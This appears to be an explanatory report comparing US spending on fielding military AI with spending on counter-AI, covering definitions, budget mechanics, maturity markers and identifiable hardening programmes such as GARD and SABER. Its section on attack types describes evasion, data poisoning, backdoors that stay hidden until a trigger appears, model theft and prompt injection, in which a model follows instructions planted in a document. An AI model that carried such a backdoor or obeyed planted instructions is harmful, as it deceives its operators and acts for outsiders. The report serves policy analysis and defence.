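# Counter-AI and Military AI: How Spending and Maturity Compare

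## What is counter-AI, and how can its maturity be judged?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to steer drones, pick out targets in camera and radar feeds, and sort intelligence for staff officers. Counter-AI means defeating an opponent's AI systems and protecting one's own from similar attacks. In the United States, publicly visible funding for putting AI into service with military units far exceeds funding for countering it. The Pentagon has asked Congress for about $103 billion for 2027 under a heading that covers low-cost autonomous systems, AI and counter-drone equipment, according to *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, describes the security risks of AI on the battlefield as "largely unknown"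 in *SABER*, its page for a programme announced in 2025.

A spending figure and an admission of ignorance suggest a gap, but they do not measure it. To measure it, we need to know what counts as counter-AI, what the budget figures mean, and what a mature effort would look like to an outsider.

### Defeating and hardening

Counter-AI has no settled meaning. C4ISRNET's *Does the US Army need a strategy to counter AI?* opens with Lieutenant General Edward Cardon, who led the task force creating the Army's Futures Command, asking whether the service needed a counter-AI strategy. Since then, The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront*, by a former leader of the CIA's digital transformation, has used the term to mean protecting AI systems from manipulation, while an essay in The Forge, an Australian Defence website, has used it to mean breaking the adversary's AI. DARPA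 applies it to attack tools that a friendly team uses on American systems to find their weaknesses.

Counter-AI has two senses, both useful if kept distinct. The offensive sense, *defeating*, means deceiving, degrading or disabling an opponent's AI. The defensive sense, *hardening*, means making one's own AI withstand deliberate attack.

Decoys are the most familiar way of defeating AI. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes an exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, where a Chinese commander spread dummy guns and fake unit signatures across the range. The other side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting misidentified them as real artillery. That side's guns opened fire, which gave away their positions, and it lost more than half its fire units before exercise control called a halt. It is hard to say how much of this to blame on the AI,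 since decoys have long fooled human observers too.

Ships use noise-making decoys to draw weapons away from themselves. In an example of hardening, a 2024 Chinese study cited by Defense One describes how an uncrewed underwater vehicle could detect and ignore these decoys while attacking a surface vessel.

Chinese military writers define counter-AI broadly. They name three targets (data, algorithms and computing power), so their definition includes missile strikes on data centres and electromagnetic noise that ties up an opponent's processors, as well as the crafted inputs that a computer scientist would recognise as an attack on AI. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, uses the same three and adds the human operator, whom she rates the most vulnerable element. Any comparison of spending depends on the definition, because there is a great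 deal of counter-AI if all jamming counts and very little if only attacks on the model do. A sensible test is whether an effort is intended to attack or protect AI.

Counter-AI work aims to make AI software fail or to keep it working under attack, whether the software flies a drone or ranks targets on a headquarters server. It differs from counter-drone work, which aims to stop an aircraft, with or without AI aboard, often by jamming its radio link or shooting it down.

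### Kinds of adversarial attack

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system err by altering what it senses, its training data or the model itself (the trained program at the system's core). Natural changes, such as snow or an unfamiliar landscape, can also make an image-recognition system less accurate, and DARPA notes that a significant amount of research has gone into helping AI cope with them. But an attacker looks for the change that does the most harm, so a system that copes with snow may still fail under attack.

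The standard vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. It classifies attacks by the type of AI, the stage of the AI's life cycle when the attack occurs, and the attacker's aims, access and knowledge.

Evasion attacks use deceptive inputs to fool a finished system. The attacker changes something in the scene so that the model misreads it, even where a person might notice nothing odd. Vassilev and colleagues cite stop signs that software mistook for speed-limit signs, and altered images that sent autonomous vehicles into the oncoming lane. A military equivalent would be a coating that makes an image-recognition system label a rocket launcher as a lorry.

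Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker slips corrupted examples into the model's training data. The resulting fault remains when the model is put into service. In one variant, the backdoor, the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, so an ordinary acceptance test can easily miss the backdoor.

Model theft may do no immediate damage. It is militarily useful because a copy lets an opponent search for weaknesses at leisure and test deceptive inputs before using them.

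Systems that generate text, such as assistants that summarise reports for staff officers, are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a document and the model follows them as though they came from its user. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, attributes misuse of these systems to their difficulty in telling harmless requests from malicious ones.

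It is less clear how much such attacks matter in war. According to Vassilev and colleagues, real-world demonstrations already exist. DARPA's programme announcement, *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), stresses that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the AI's inner workings. The two claims are compatible, because a doctored sign on a public road is a real-world test but reveals little about whether an attack would work against an unfamiliar model viewing a moving vehicle through smoke from several kilometres away.

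Kunertova argues that military AI brings no new kinds of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks, but that the damage grows once commanders depend on the systems. If she is right, some hardening is already done as cybersecurity, and a search of public documents for "counter-AI" will undercount it.

According to GAO, NIST and others have found that no AI system can be fully secured. Maturity therefore has to mean something like routinely finding weaknesses and dealing with them before an opponent discovers them.

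### How to read a US defence budget

A budget line is a separately named item that Congress can see and fund. The public list of research lines is Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), where the initials stand for research, development, test and evaluation. One Army line, for advanced counter-drone technology, has $7.8 million in enacted money for fiscal 2026 and a request of $156.5 million for 2027. (Fiscal years begin on 1 October of the year before.)

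Readers most often miss the difference between "enacted" and "request" figures. For example, the Department of Defense's *FY 2026 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* lists a request of $416.1 million for the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, the office that oversees realistic combat testing. Congress enacted $336.1 million. For 2027 the administration has requested $112.4 million, a proposed cut that Congress has not yet decided on.

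In early December 2026, Congress had still not decided on full-year defence funding. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) found the total still in doubt, and *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that a stopgap law was keeping the government open until 11 December. CSIS explains that the Pentagon cannot begin new programmes under a stopgap unless Congress grants an exception. A new counter-AI budget line would therefore have to wait. The annual defence authorisation act sets policy and provides no money, although news reports often attach large sums to it.

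Defence money is also either discretionary or mandatory. The Congressional Research Service's *Distinguishing Between Discretionary and Mandatory Spending* (2025) defines discretionary spending as money provided by appropriations acts, which Congress normally passes every year, and mandatory spending as money provided by other laws. Mandatory spending traditionally paid for health care and income support, but Congress has recently also used it for defence through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate by a simple majority.

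All of the $103 billion intended for autonomy and AI is mandatory funding, which makes it vulnerable. In August 2026, according to CSIS, the House and Senate budget resolutions left room for $60 billion of mandatory defence money, against the $350 billion that the administration wanted. Congress can also move money between the mandatory and discretionary categories. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a bill that would provide as discretionary funds nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as mandatory. Anyone who follows only one category from year to year may mistake such a transfer for a surge or collapse in funding.

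Mandatory funding is also harder to trace. The 2025 reconciliation law funded both broad purposes and specific weapons, but the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) notes that it came without the usual explanatory report tying each provision to a budget line. CSIS similarly complains that most of the 2027 request would go to department-wide accounts with little public detail about the activities they would fund.

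The defense budget also separates procurement, which buys equipment for the forces, from research, which covers everything from laboratory science to upgrades of weapons already in service. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains the codes that distinguish these kinds of research work. Codes 6.1 to 6.3 cover basic research, applied research and advanced technology development, which together received $18.9 billion in 2025. Code 6.7, which covers the development of operational systems, received $51.8 billion. A counter-AI project funded under 6.2 is still applied research, while funding under 6.7 or procurement suggests that units have the technology or soon will.

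Of the $343.7 billion that the Pentagon requested for research in 2027, $58.7 billion, or about 17 per cent, is listed only as "Classified Programs", with no public description. Tools for defeating a rival's AI may well be included there, because they lose much of their value once the rival knows of them. Their absence from the public budget is therefore weak evidence that they aren't being funded. For hardening, the same absence is somewhat stronger evidence, though the cost of hardening a drone's software may be included in the drone's budget line.

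Names can also mislead in the other direction. Three Army research lines with "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in their titles received a total of $68.2 million for 2026, and the 2027 request includes nothing for any of them. The R-1 lists amounts but not reasons, so these figures aren't enough to conclude that the Army has given up AI research.

### Who checks, and what they can see

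Besides the budget, outsiders can use the findings of three official bodies that examine the Pentagon's work. These include GAO, which works for Congress, and the Pentagon's inspector general, who audits and investigates from inside the department but is independent of the people under examination. An audit can establish whether a plan exists, who is in charge of it and whether anyone followed it, but not whether a target-recognition model would survive a deliberate attack if nobody has ever mounted one.

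The operational testing office, formally the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), comes closer to answering that question. In operational testing, typical users work with a complete system under realistic combat conditions, and the office oversees the tests independently of the programmes concerned. The results cover only the conditions tested, so a drone that finds every target on a range without decoys may still be fooled by them. Some systems also reach units through the middle tier of acquisition, a procurement route for rapid prototyping and fielding that skips some traditional steps, which may leave the office with less to examine.

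All three bodies review American programmes and cannot inspect an opponent's AI, so they can tell the public much more about hardening American AI than about defeating an opponent's.

### Five marks of maturity

Dividing what the Pentagon spends on counter-AI by what it spends on AI doesn't show how mature counter-AI is, because nobody knows what the right ratio is. An inflatable radar decoy or a small team of testers costs very little compared with a fleet of drones, so a low ratio could be adequate.

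Congress can also approve money that the Pentagon has yet to use. CSIS reports that in 2026 Democratic senators questioned the need for more defence funds while part of the previous year's reconciliation money remained unobligated, meaning that the Pentagon had not yet committed it. Spending the money does not always improve capability either. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that one-time infusions of cash will not by themselves bring progress in areas such as munitions and drones. The committee has an interest in making this argument because it controls the yearly appropriations that it recommends instead. Still, the argument applies fairly well to counter-AI, because attack methods keep changing and last year's tests become outdated.

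Maturity is better judged by what an outsider could observe if an armed force had a working counter-AI effort. We use five such signs as a working standard, which has no official status.

1. A funded budget line. Congress has provided money under a recognisable name, as it has for the Army's counter-drone research. A request on its own earns half a mark at most.
2. A responsible owner. A particular office or official has the job and answers for it. The 2026 defence authorisation act goes some way towards this for hardening: it tells the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states, according to Lawfare.
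3. Trained people. Operators can recognise when someone has manipulated their system, and the force has AI red teams, groups with authority to attack a friendly AI system as an enemy would. The Chinese military press, Defense One reports, urges that war games give officers practice in overruling bad machine advice.
4. A repeatable test method, with facilities. A second team could run the same attack on the same system and get a comparable result. The 2026 act also orders security standards for military AI that will bind contractors, Lawfare notes, but a standard means little until someone can test whether a product meets it.
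5. Results that change fielding decisions. Commanders or programme managers have delayed, altered or withdrawn a system because testers found it too easy to fool. For the defeating half, the equivalent is a tool that passed its trials and went to units.

The fifth mark deserves the most weight, because an armed force could have the other four and still field vulnerable systems. It is also the hardest to observe, since a programme manager has little reason to publicise that a red team beat the product. Combat experience will not easily provide the missing evidence. Kunertova warns that as AI-enabled systems grow more complex, foreign interference becomes difficult to distinguish from an ordinary malfunction, so a unit whose AI misses a target may never learn whether an enemy interfered.

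## How much money and attention goes to fielding military AI?

The Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomy in fiscal 2026, the first year autonomy had its own category in the department's budget. For fiscal 2027 it asked for $102.5 billion under the heading "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". The nearly eightfold difference does not measure growth in spending, because the two figures cover different things and both are requests. Congress has not passed the law that would provide the $102.5 billion.

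### Comparing the two requests

The $13.4 billion was for autonomous systems only. The Pentagon (also called the Department of War since September 2025) asked separately for $3.1 billion to counter hostile drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The closest equivalents for 2027, from the Department of War's budget *Overview* (2026), are $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems and $20.6 billion for countering drones. By that comparison, the request for autonomy roughly quadrupled.

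Nearly all of that growth depends on a new reconciliation law, which the administration wants to provide $39.2 billion of the $54.0 billion. The other $14.8 billion is only about a tenth more than the whole 2026 request. That comparison is rough because the Pentagon may have sorted its programmes differently in the two years.

Counter-drone work depends less on the new law. Without the $14.4 billion of reconciliation money, $6.2 billion remains, twice the 2026 request. So outside reconciliation, the request for stopping drones is growing much faster than the request for autonomous systems. Some of the counter-drone money might count as counter-AI spending, where the equipment attacks the drone's software.

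These remainders match what officials told reporters in April. DefenseScoop reported that Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, described $53.6 billion for one package of drone programmes and another $21 billion for related work. The $21 billion is the sum of $14.8 billion and $6.2 billion. The $53.6 billion already includes $14.4 billion for countering drones, so adding the full counter-drone figure of $20.6 billion to it would count that $14.4 billion twice.

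### What the $102.5 billion would buy

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the $350 billion mandatory request into eight headings. Technology and autonomy, the second largest after the defence industrial base, has four programmes. The largest, Drone Dominance, has five parts.

| Programme or part | Request ($ billion) | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
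| **Drone Dominance** | **53.6** | |
| Asset purchases | 16.9 | Uncrewed vehicles for air, land, sea surface and underwater |
| Counter-unmanned systems | 14.4 | Fixed and mobile defences and interceptors, with protection for more than 250 sites |
| Contested logistics | 13.5 | Leased sites and thousands of container platforms to keep drones supplied under attack |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | Software and interfaces that let autonomous systems work together |
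| Force generation | 4.3 | Personnel, exercises and upkeep |
| **Sovereign AI infrastructure** | **46.0** | Government-owned computing centres and portable computing for units |
| **AI-enabled deterrence** | **2.4** | Classified |
| **Pace-setting projects** | **0.5** | AI for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance |

Not all of this is AI. A shipping container has no AI in it, and a human may steer an uncrewed boat by radio. Only four entries are plainly for AI software or the computers that run it: collaborative autonomy, sovereign infrastructure, deterrence and the pace-setting projects. They total $53.4 billion. A broader count, which includes everything under the heading except the counter-drone money, gives $88.1 billion. The 2027 mandatory request to field AI is therefore roughly $53 billion to $88 billion, depending on the definition used.

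Even the lower figure includes a lot of money for infrastructure that makes fielding possible but that units don't fight with. The $46.0 billion would pay for regional computing centres in the United States and abroad, some of them beside the headquarters that direct operations. These would replace what the Pentagon describes as scattered clusters, bought as the need arose, of graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models.

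The Department of War's summary volume lists another total that is closer to the ordinary meaning of fielding. It comes to $58.5 billion for AI and for a project to connect all the services' sensors, commanders and weapons. Most of that is the same $46.0 billion for infrastructure. Another $6.8 billion would put AI into platforms, systems and daily work, and $2.2 billion would go to research. The Maven Smart System, which helps staff find and process targets, and a related network for directing fire would get $2.3 billion. The $6.8 billion is probably the best single estimate of what the Pentagon wants to spend on adding AI to things people already use.

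The public descriptions of the four programmes do not mention protecting AI from deliberate attack. Some of the software money could still pay for that, and the classified programme could include it too.

### Why the published figures disagree

Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* put the cost of sovereign AI infrastructure at $4.2 billion, less than a tenth of the figure above. Both numbers come from official documents. Defence Blog used the public list of procurement lines, in which one line carries the programme's name. The Department of War's itemised mandatory request shows two more sources of money:

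- $12.3 billion for operation and maintenance at the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks
- $4.2 billion for procurement at the same agency, the line that Defence Blog found
- $29.5 billion for procurement under "Major Equipment, OSD", a general line for the Office of the Secretary of Defense

The three items total $46.0 billion. A search of the procurement list for "artificial intelligence" would miss the largest, $29.5 billion of AI money in a general equipment line, because the line's title doesn't mention AI. A counter-AI project costing a few million could easily be missed in the same way.

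The second mismatch concerns the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon team for buying and integrating drones. DefenseScoop reported a request of up to $54.6 billion for the group, compared with $225.9 million in 2026. The itemised mandatory request puts all $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance in the group's research line, which is about $1.0 billion less than DefenseScoop's figure. The higher figure probably also includes a discretionary request, because the Pentagon's list of research lines covers both mandatory and discretionary funding. If so, about $1.0 billion of the request would not depend on reconciliation, and that alone is more than four times the group's 2026 budget.

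The programme's money also comes from a budget line for prototypes, a stage of research that normally comes well before equipment reaches units, yet it includes $16.9 billion for buying uncrewed systems. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who oversees the Pentagon's resource planning, defended this at the April briefing. He argued that drones change within weeks, so the department would buy small batches of many designs, which research money allows. Hurst added that the drone money would go into existing systems and technologies. The budget code therefore makes the programme look less mature than officials say it is, and codes alone are a poor guide to how close military AI is to being fielded.

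### What has Congress enacted?

Congress has not enacted a full-year defence budget for 2027 or approved the $350 billion in reconciliation money. The Department of War acknowledges in a footnote to its budget table that it is assuming a later bill will provide that money.

In the meantime, the stopgap law freezes the Pentagon's spending levels (Hadley 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*). Negotiators ended the weekend of 5 and 6 December without a deal (Cohen 2026, *BGOV Budget*). The freeze affects new programmes most. Sovereign AI infrastructure had no procurement money in 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog, so it probably counts as a new programme and has to wait.

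The prospects for reconciliation were already poor in the summer. By August, members of Congress were discussing a smaller package, mainly to pay for the war with Iran, according to Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 Spending Plans* (2026). Democrats then won the House of Representatives in the November elections and take control on 3 January. Reconciliation works only when one party can pass a bill by itself, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon's $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* had predicted that Democrats would certainly block such a bill if they won either chamber. After the elections, McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged that reconciliation was probably no longer an option.

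McDougall also reported that the presumed next chair of the House Armed Services Committee was talking about capping defence spending at $1 trillion. In 2026 the Pentagon had $1,009 billion, including $151.5 billion in mandatory funding from the 2025 reconciliation law. A $1 trillion cap would keep the budget close to its 2026 level, leaving little room for a new programme of $46 billion or $54 billion unless other spending were cut.

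Some of the drone money may still come through the yearly spending bills. The House Appropriations Committee advanced its fiscal 2027 defense spending bill on 24 June by 34 votes to 27, according to Ripon Advance's *House appropriators pass Calvert's FY 2027 defense spending bill* (2026). House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Defense* reports that the bill provides $1,072 billion, the amount the administration requested for it.

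The Senate Appropriations Committee's version goes further on drones. It would give an additional $3 billion in discretionary funds to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and another $2 billion to the joint task force that leads counter-drone work. The committee's text, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a draft in mid-November. The $3 billion is less than 6 per cent of the Drone Dominance request but about 13 times what the group received in 2026.

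Neither bill is law, and the totals may well fall. Rosenberg and Rainey report that Todd Harrison, a budget expert at the American Enterprise Institute, sees "zero" chance that Congress will approve the administration's full discretionary defence request. In early December officials were discussing a smaller increase aimed at munitions. Hurst put the need for munitions at $45 billion, according to Cohen. AI and drones will have to compete for money with replacements for missiles the armed forces have already fired.

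### New organisations for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon has been reorganising for autonomous warfare without waiting for this money. In 2023 the Biden administration launched Replicator to deliver several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds, according to Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group succeeded Replicator that year. Officials have said little about the group's progress. Hurst calls it a "pathfinder" that tests companies' drones and the software that coordinates them, gives the makers feedback, and leaves many of the resulting programmes to the armed services.

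A much larger organisation may follow. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*), one of the top-level headquarters that each direct forces from several services for a region or type of operation. Every service would also set up its own component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

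The Pentagon has a short timetable for setting up its Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November from the team designing the command. The team planned to give the services direction on robotics career fields by 4 December and to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by 31 December. The Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander, a four-star officer, by 7 January, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

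The new autonomous command could still fail to appear, or appear in a weaker form. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. Without it, according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers. The start-up funds are also uncertain because they are to come from the same doubtful reconciliation bill, as Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*.

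Still, if the plan succeeds, fielding drones will have a responsible owner of the highest rank, the second of the five marks of maturity. The mission statement Vincent quotes is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed systems quickly and in quantity, and to make fighting them cost the enemy more than they cost the United States. It includes nothing about defeating an opponent's AI or hardening one's own. Mission statements omit most of what a headquarters does, so the command could take on that work later, but nobody has publicly assigned it.

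The Pentagon's Maven project shows what years of attention to military AI can produce. It began in 2017 as a way to find objects in imagery with computer vision, and the current system, made by the software company Palantir, supports targeting more broadly. A National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official cited by Steckler says that computer vision raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000. With Maven speeding up the work, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran.

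These numbers show that at least one military AI system is well past the planning and prototype stages. They measure only speed, so they do not show how many of the targets were correctly identified or whether Iran tried to deceive the software.

### Is fielding itself immature?

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, argues that the United States is much further from an AI-enabled force than its budgets and speeches suggest. Hegseth's AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" military, but most systems in use today are narrow tools that help people process data. Steckler finds eight bottlenecks in his test case, autonomous drones: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration with other systems, and oversight. If he is right, comparisons that contrast mature military AI fielding with immature counter-AI overstate how mature the fielding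 is.

A small drone can carry only a small processor, and Steckler reports that the best object-detection models for such hardware perform about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. Training data from real battlefields is also scarce. In Ukraine, AI guidance modules can cost as little as $300. Steckler cites a CSIS finding that AI-assisted navigation there raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The AI helps pilots through the last stretch of a flight, but every one of these drones still needs at least one human pilot, and Ukraine has fielded hardly any AI that replaces the pilot.

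Steckler's best evidence on culture comes from his own career. From 2014 the Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow, an ageing reconnaissance drone. Units began leaving their Shadows at home when they deployed because they had better sources of information. The Army still kept the scheme until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. Official reports of successful fielding therefore deserve some suspicion, since a unit can own a system, train on it and win awards with it without intending to take it to war.

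Replicator ran into bureaucracy because its founders, hoping to move faster, gave it no budget line of its own. The money came from the services, so they insisted on using their existing contracts, and a committee of their officers picked the aircraft. Most of the drones delivered were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had struggled in Ukraine, where most expendable drones cost under $1,000. Fielding therefore lacked the first mark of maturity quite recently, and its results suffered.

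A bigger budget would not quickly remove the industrial bottleneck. US rules limit Chinese components in weapons, and one manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in America is 100 times more expensive as a result. Spending $16.9 billion on uncrewed systems could mean buying whatever is available, including immature designs. But SpektreWorks, a firm with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for an attack drone called LUCAS, and it was flying in combat against Iran less than a year later.

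The objection applies much better to drones than to software. Steckler himself says that software tools are simpler to build and scale, and Maven supports this. The comparison with counter-AI should therefore treat the two separately. Targeting software is already in heavy use, so any weakness in it is dangerous now and hardening it is urgent. Large autonomous swarms have mostly not been fielded yet, so there is time to test and harden them first.

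That time could run out suddenly. Steckler expects a major war with a rival such as China to remove most of the barriers to fielding, because the threat would increase political will and funding. Fielding would then speed up, and any hardening work not already under way would start late. He warns against deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing capacity for the sake of speed and recommends investing in red-teaming, partly because troops will not use systems they do not trust.

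His study also makes it harder to separate fielding from hardening. He counts resistance to deception among the technical problems that drone makers must solve before autonomy can work in combat. US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees, and both sides in Ukraine use inflatable and plywood decoys. A drone that attacks decoys is not ready for service, so teaching it to recognise them is part of finishing the product. It is therefore more likely that fielding money, under headings such as collaborative autonomy, already pays for some hardening.

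A fair comparison sets requests against requests, enacted money against enacted money, and systems in service against counter-AI tools in service. Comparing the $102.5 billion request with the enacted budget of a small research programme would greatly exaggerate the gap. The $225.9 million that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group received for 2026 is a better match for such a programme, though it leaves out Maven and all of the military services' own spending on drones.

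## How much is spent on defeating AI and on hardening it?

No line in the Pentagon's unclassified research budget for 2026 or 2027 has counter-AI, adversarial robustness or AI assurance in its title. The clearest public figures for hardening are two research awards that total $8.6 million. Counter-AI spending equals anywhere from 0.06 per cent to more than 20 per cent of what the Pentagon is seeking for autonomy and AI, depending on what one counts.

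The range is wide because the budget documents give no total for counter-AI. An outsider has to work one out by searching the titles of budget lines, then the descriptions of individual projects, then contract awards. Each search turns up items that the previous one missed.

### Searching the titles

The Department of War's research list for 2027 has more than a thousand lines and shows 2026 funding beside each request. No title contains the word "adversarial", and the only one containing "robust" is Cyber Command's "Robust Infrastructure and Access". The titles containing "assured" or "assurance" cover microchips, navigation signals and the siting of installations, among other things, but none concerns AI.

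Several neighbouring kinds of work do have lines of their own (in millions of dollars):

| Research lines | Enacted, 2026 | Request, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic warfare (eight Army lines) | 454.0 | 524.5 |
| Counter-drone systems (five Army lines) | 260.2 | 542.9 |
| Anti-tamper technology (Army, Navy and Air Force) | 74.7 | 140.7 |
| Cyber resilience of weapons (Air Force) | 45.6 | 44.4 |
| Cognitive electromagnetic warfare (Air Force) | 23.9 | 50.5 |
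| Tactical deception (Air Force) | 13.5 | 48.9 |
| Counter-AI, adversarial robustness or AI assurance | no line | no line |

Some of this money may pay for counter-AI work that isn't labeled as such. Anti-tamper technology makes it harder for an enemy who captures a weapon to learn how it works. Capturing a drone is also an obvious way to steal the AI model aboard, so anti-tamper work could protect AI too. The tactical deception line may pay for decoys that fool software as well as people. Cognitive electromagnetic warfare is more likely to count as military AI, since the term usually means jammers that use machine learning to respond to unfamiliar signals.

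The table also shows that the Pentagon gives protective work its own line when it sees a separate job to do. The Army added new lines for applied and advanced research on countering small drones in its 2026 request, and it could have done the same for hardening AI.

That is still weak evidence of neglect, because a title search is unreliable even for AI itself. Lines with "artificial intelligence" in their titles received $430.1 million in 2025 and $111.6 million in 2026, and the 2027 request for them is $24.8 million. The Pentagon wants $46.0 billion for AI computing in that same year, so the drop in these lines doesn't show that it is giving up AI research.

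Most of the drop comes from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Research lines with its name fell from $349.5 million in 2025 to $14.1 million in 2026. Some of its work has probably moved to lines with vaguer names. One called "Alpha-1 Development Activities" grew from $48.5 million to $645.9 million over the same period.

The Department of War requested $41.2 million for the Army's three AI research lines in 2026, and Congress provided $68.2 million. The titles do not show whether any of the extra $27 million went to hardening.

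Much of the known hardening research takes place at DARPA, but its budget is the hardest to read in this way. Its $5.0 billion request for 2027 has only nine lines, the largest of which is "Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics" at $1.6 billion. A programme costing a few million dollars a year would not show up at that level of detail.

### Counting from the descriptions

Each title has a longer entry in the justification books, where the armed services and agencies explain their budget requests to Congress. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used these books to count military AI research. It is the best public model for a count of counter-AI, and it also shows why such a count is difficult.

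The researchers took the 2020 budget books of the Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and DARPA and kept only basic, applied and advanced research. This left 143 budget lines, divided into 674 projects and then into 2,312 smaller pieces that the researchers called components. They searched every description for AI terms such as "machine learning" and "object recognition", and for a separate list of autonomy terms. They classed 287 components, or 12 per cent, as related to AI.

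Turning those matches into dollars was harder. Adding up the AI components gives $5.9 billion for 2018 to 2020. Adding up whole budget lines related to AI gives the same total, but only by coincidence. For advanced research alone, the component method gives $1.3 billion and the line method $0.2 billion. A third method, which counts the AI-related lines plus AI projects and components found under other lines, gives $11.6 billion.

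Counting whole budget lines can greatly overstate AI spending. The Air Force's University Research Initiatives, due to cost $1.15 billion between 2018 and 2024, counted as an AI line because its description mentions AI among many other subjects, yet none of its six components contained an AI keyword. Counting only components with AI keywords understates spending, because some projects do not break down their costs that far. The researchers also suspected that programme managers mentioned AI because it was fashionable.

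Estimates of AI spending also vary with the counting method. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), Bloomberg Government found 305 unclassified research programmes, worth $5.0 billion, that mentioned AI or machine learning in the 2021 budget request. The Pentagon's own figure for AI that year was $800 million. One reason for such gaps is that a project to put AI on a drone may include the cost of the drone.

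Konaev and colleagues gave no figure for the share of spending on security and robustness. They judged that a keyword search would either miss many relevant programmes or include unrelated ones, so they read the programme descriptions. They found several programmes devoted to resisting deception and attack, but most of the hundreds they reviewed did not mention safety or security. Experts they consulted, including some inside the Pentagon, largely agreed with that assessment.

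Their refusal to produce a number was sensible, because the obvious search terms are ambiguous. A search for "adversarial" also finds "generative adversarial network", a way of training AI with no enemy involved. One Navy project promised AI that could work in a "harsh and adversarial environment", which might mean that it could resist deception or only that it could cope with a poor radio link. The Army sought "robust" autonomy algorithms but did not make clear whether the algorithms had to handle physical conditions such as mud or an opponent.

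The researchers found the word "trust" in only 11 of the study's 287 AI components, about 4 per cent. They counted it to study whether people rely on machines too much or too little, so the figure does not measure the share spent on hardening.

The descriptions show that an Army basic research effort included AI-enabled cybersecurity meant to withstand enemy deception, in support of "Army counter-AI against near-peer adversaries". So the Army was using the term "counter-AI" in its budget documents by 2020, but several levels below the title of any budget line, where a title search would have missed it. Similar entries may well exist in the 2027 books.

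These findings are six years old. Programme descriptions are also short, so a programme can test its software against attack without its description mentioning it. The study is still better evidence of neglect than the titles are, because the researchers read what programme managers chose to emphasise.

### The programmes that can be identified

GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) was DARPA's best-known hardening programme until it ended in 2024. Konaev and colleagues list it under basic research. By their figures, the 19 AI components of DARPA's main basic research line came to $483 million over three years, or about $8 million a year each. GARD may have cost much more or less than that average.

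DARPA followed it with SABER, which develops ways to attack American battlefield AI to find its weaknesses. In February 2026 the agency made two awards under the programme, of $3.9 million and $4.7 million. Together they equal about 0.18 per cent of DARPA's $4.8 billion for that year. Total spending on SABER may be higher, since a programme can have other contractors and costs of its own.

Spending on AI Forge is harder to estimate because this research effort has no line of its own in the research list and only part of its work is on robustness. Counting the whole effort as hardening would overstate hardening spending, just as counting a whole drone as AI overstates AI spending.

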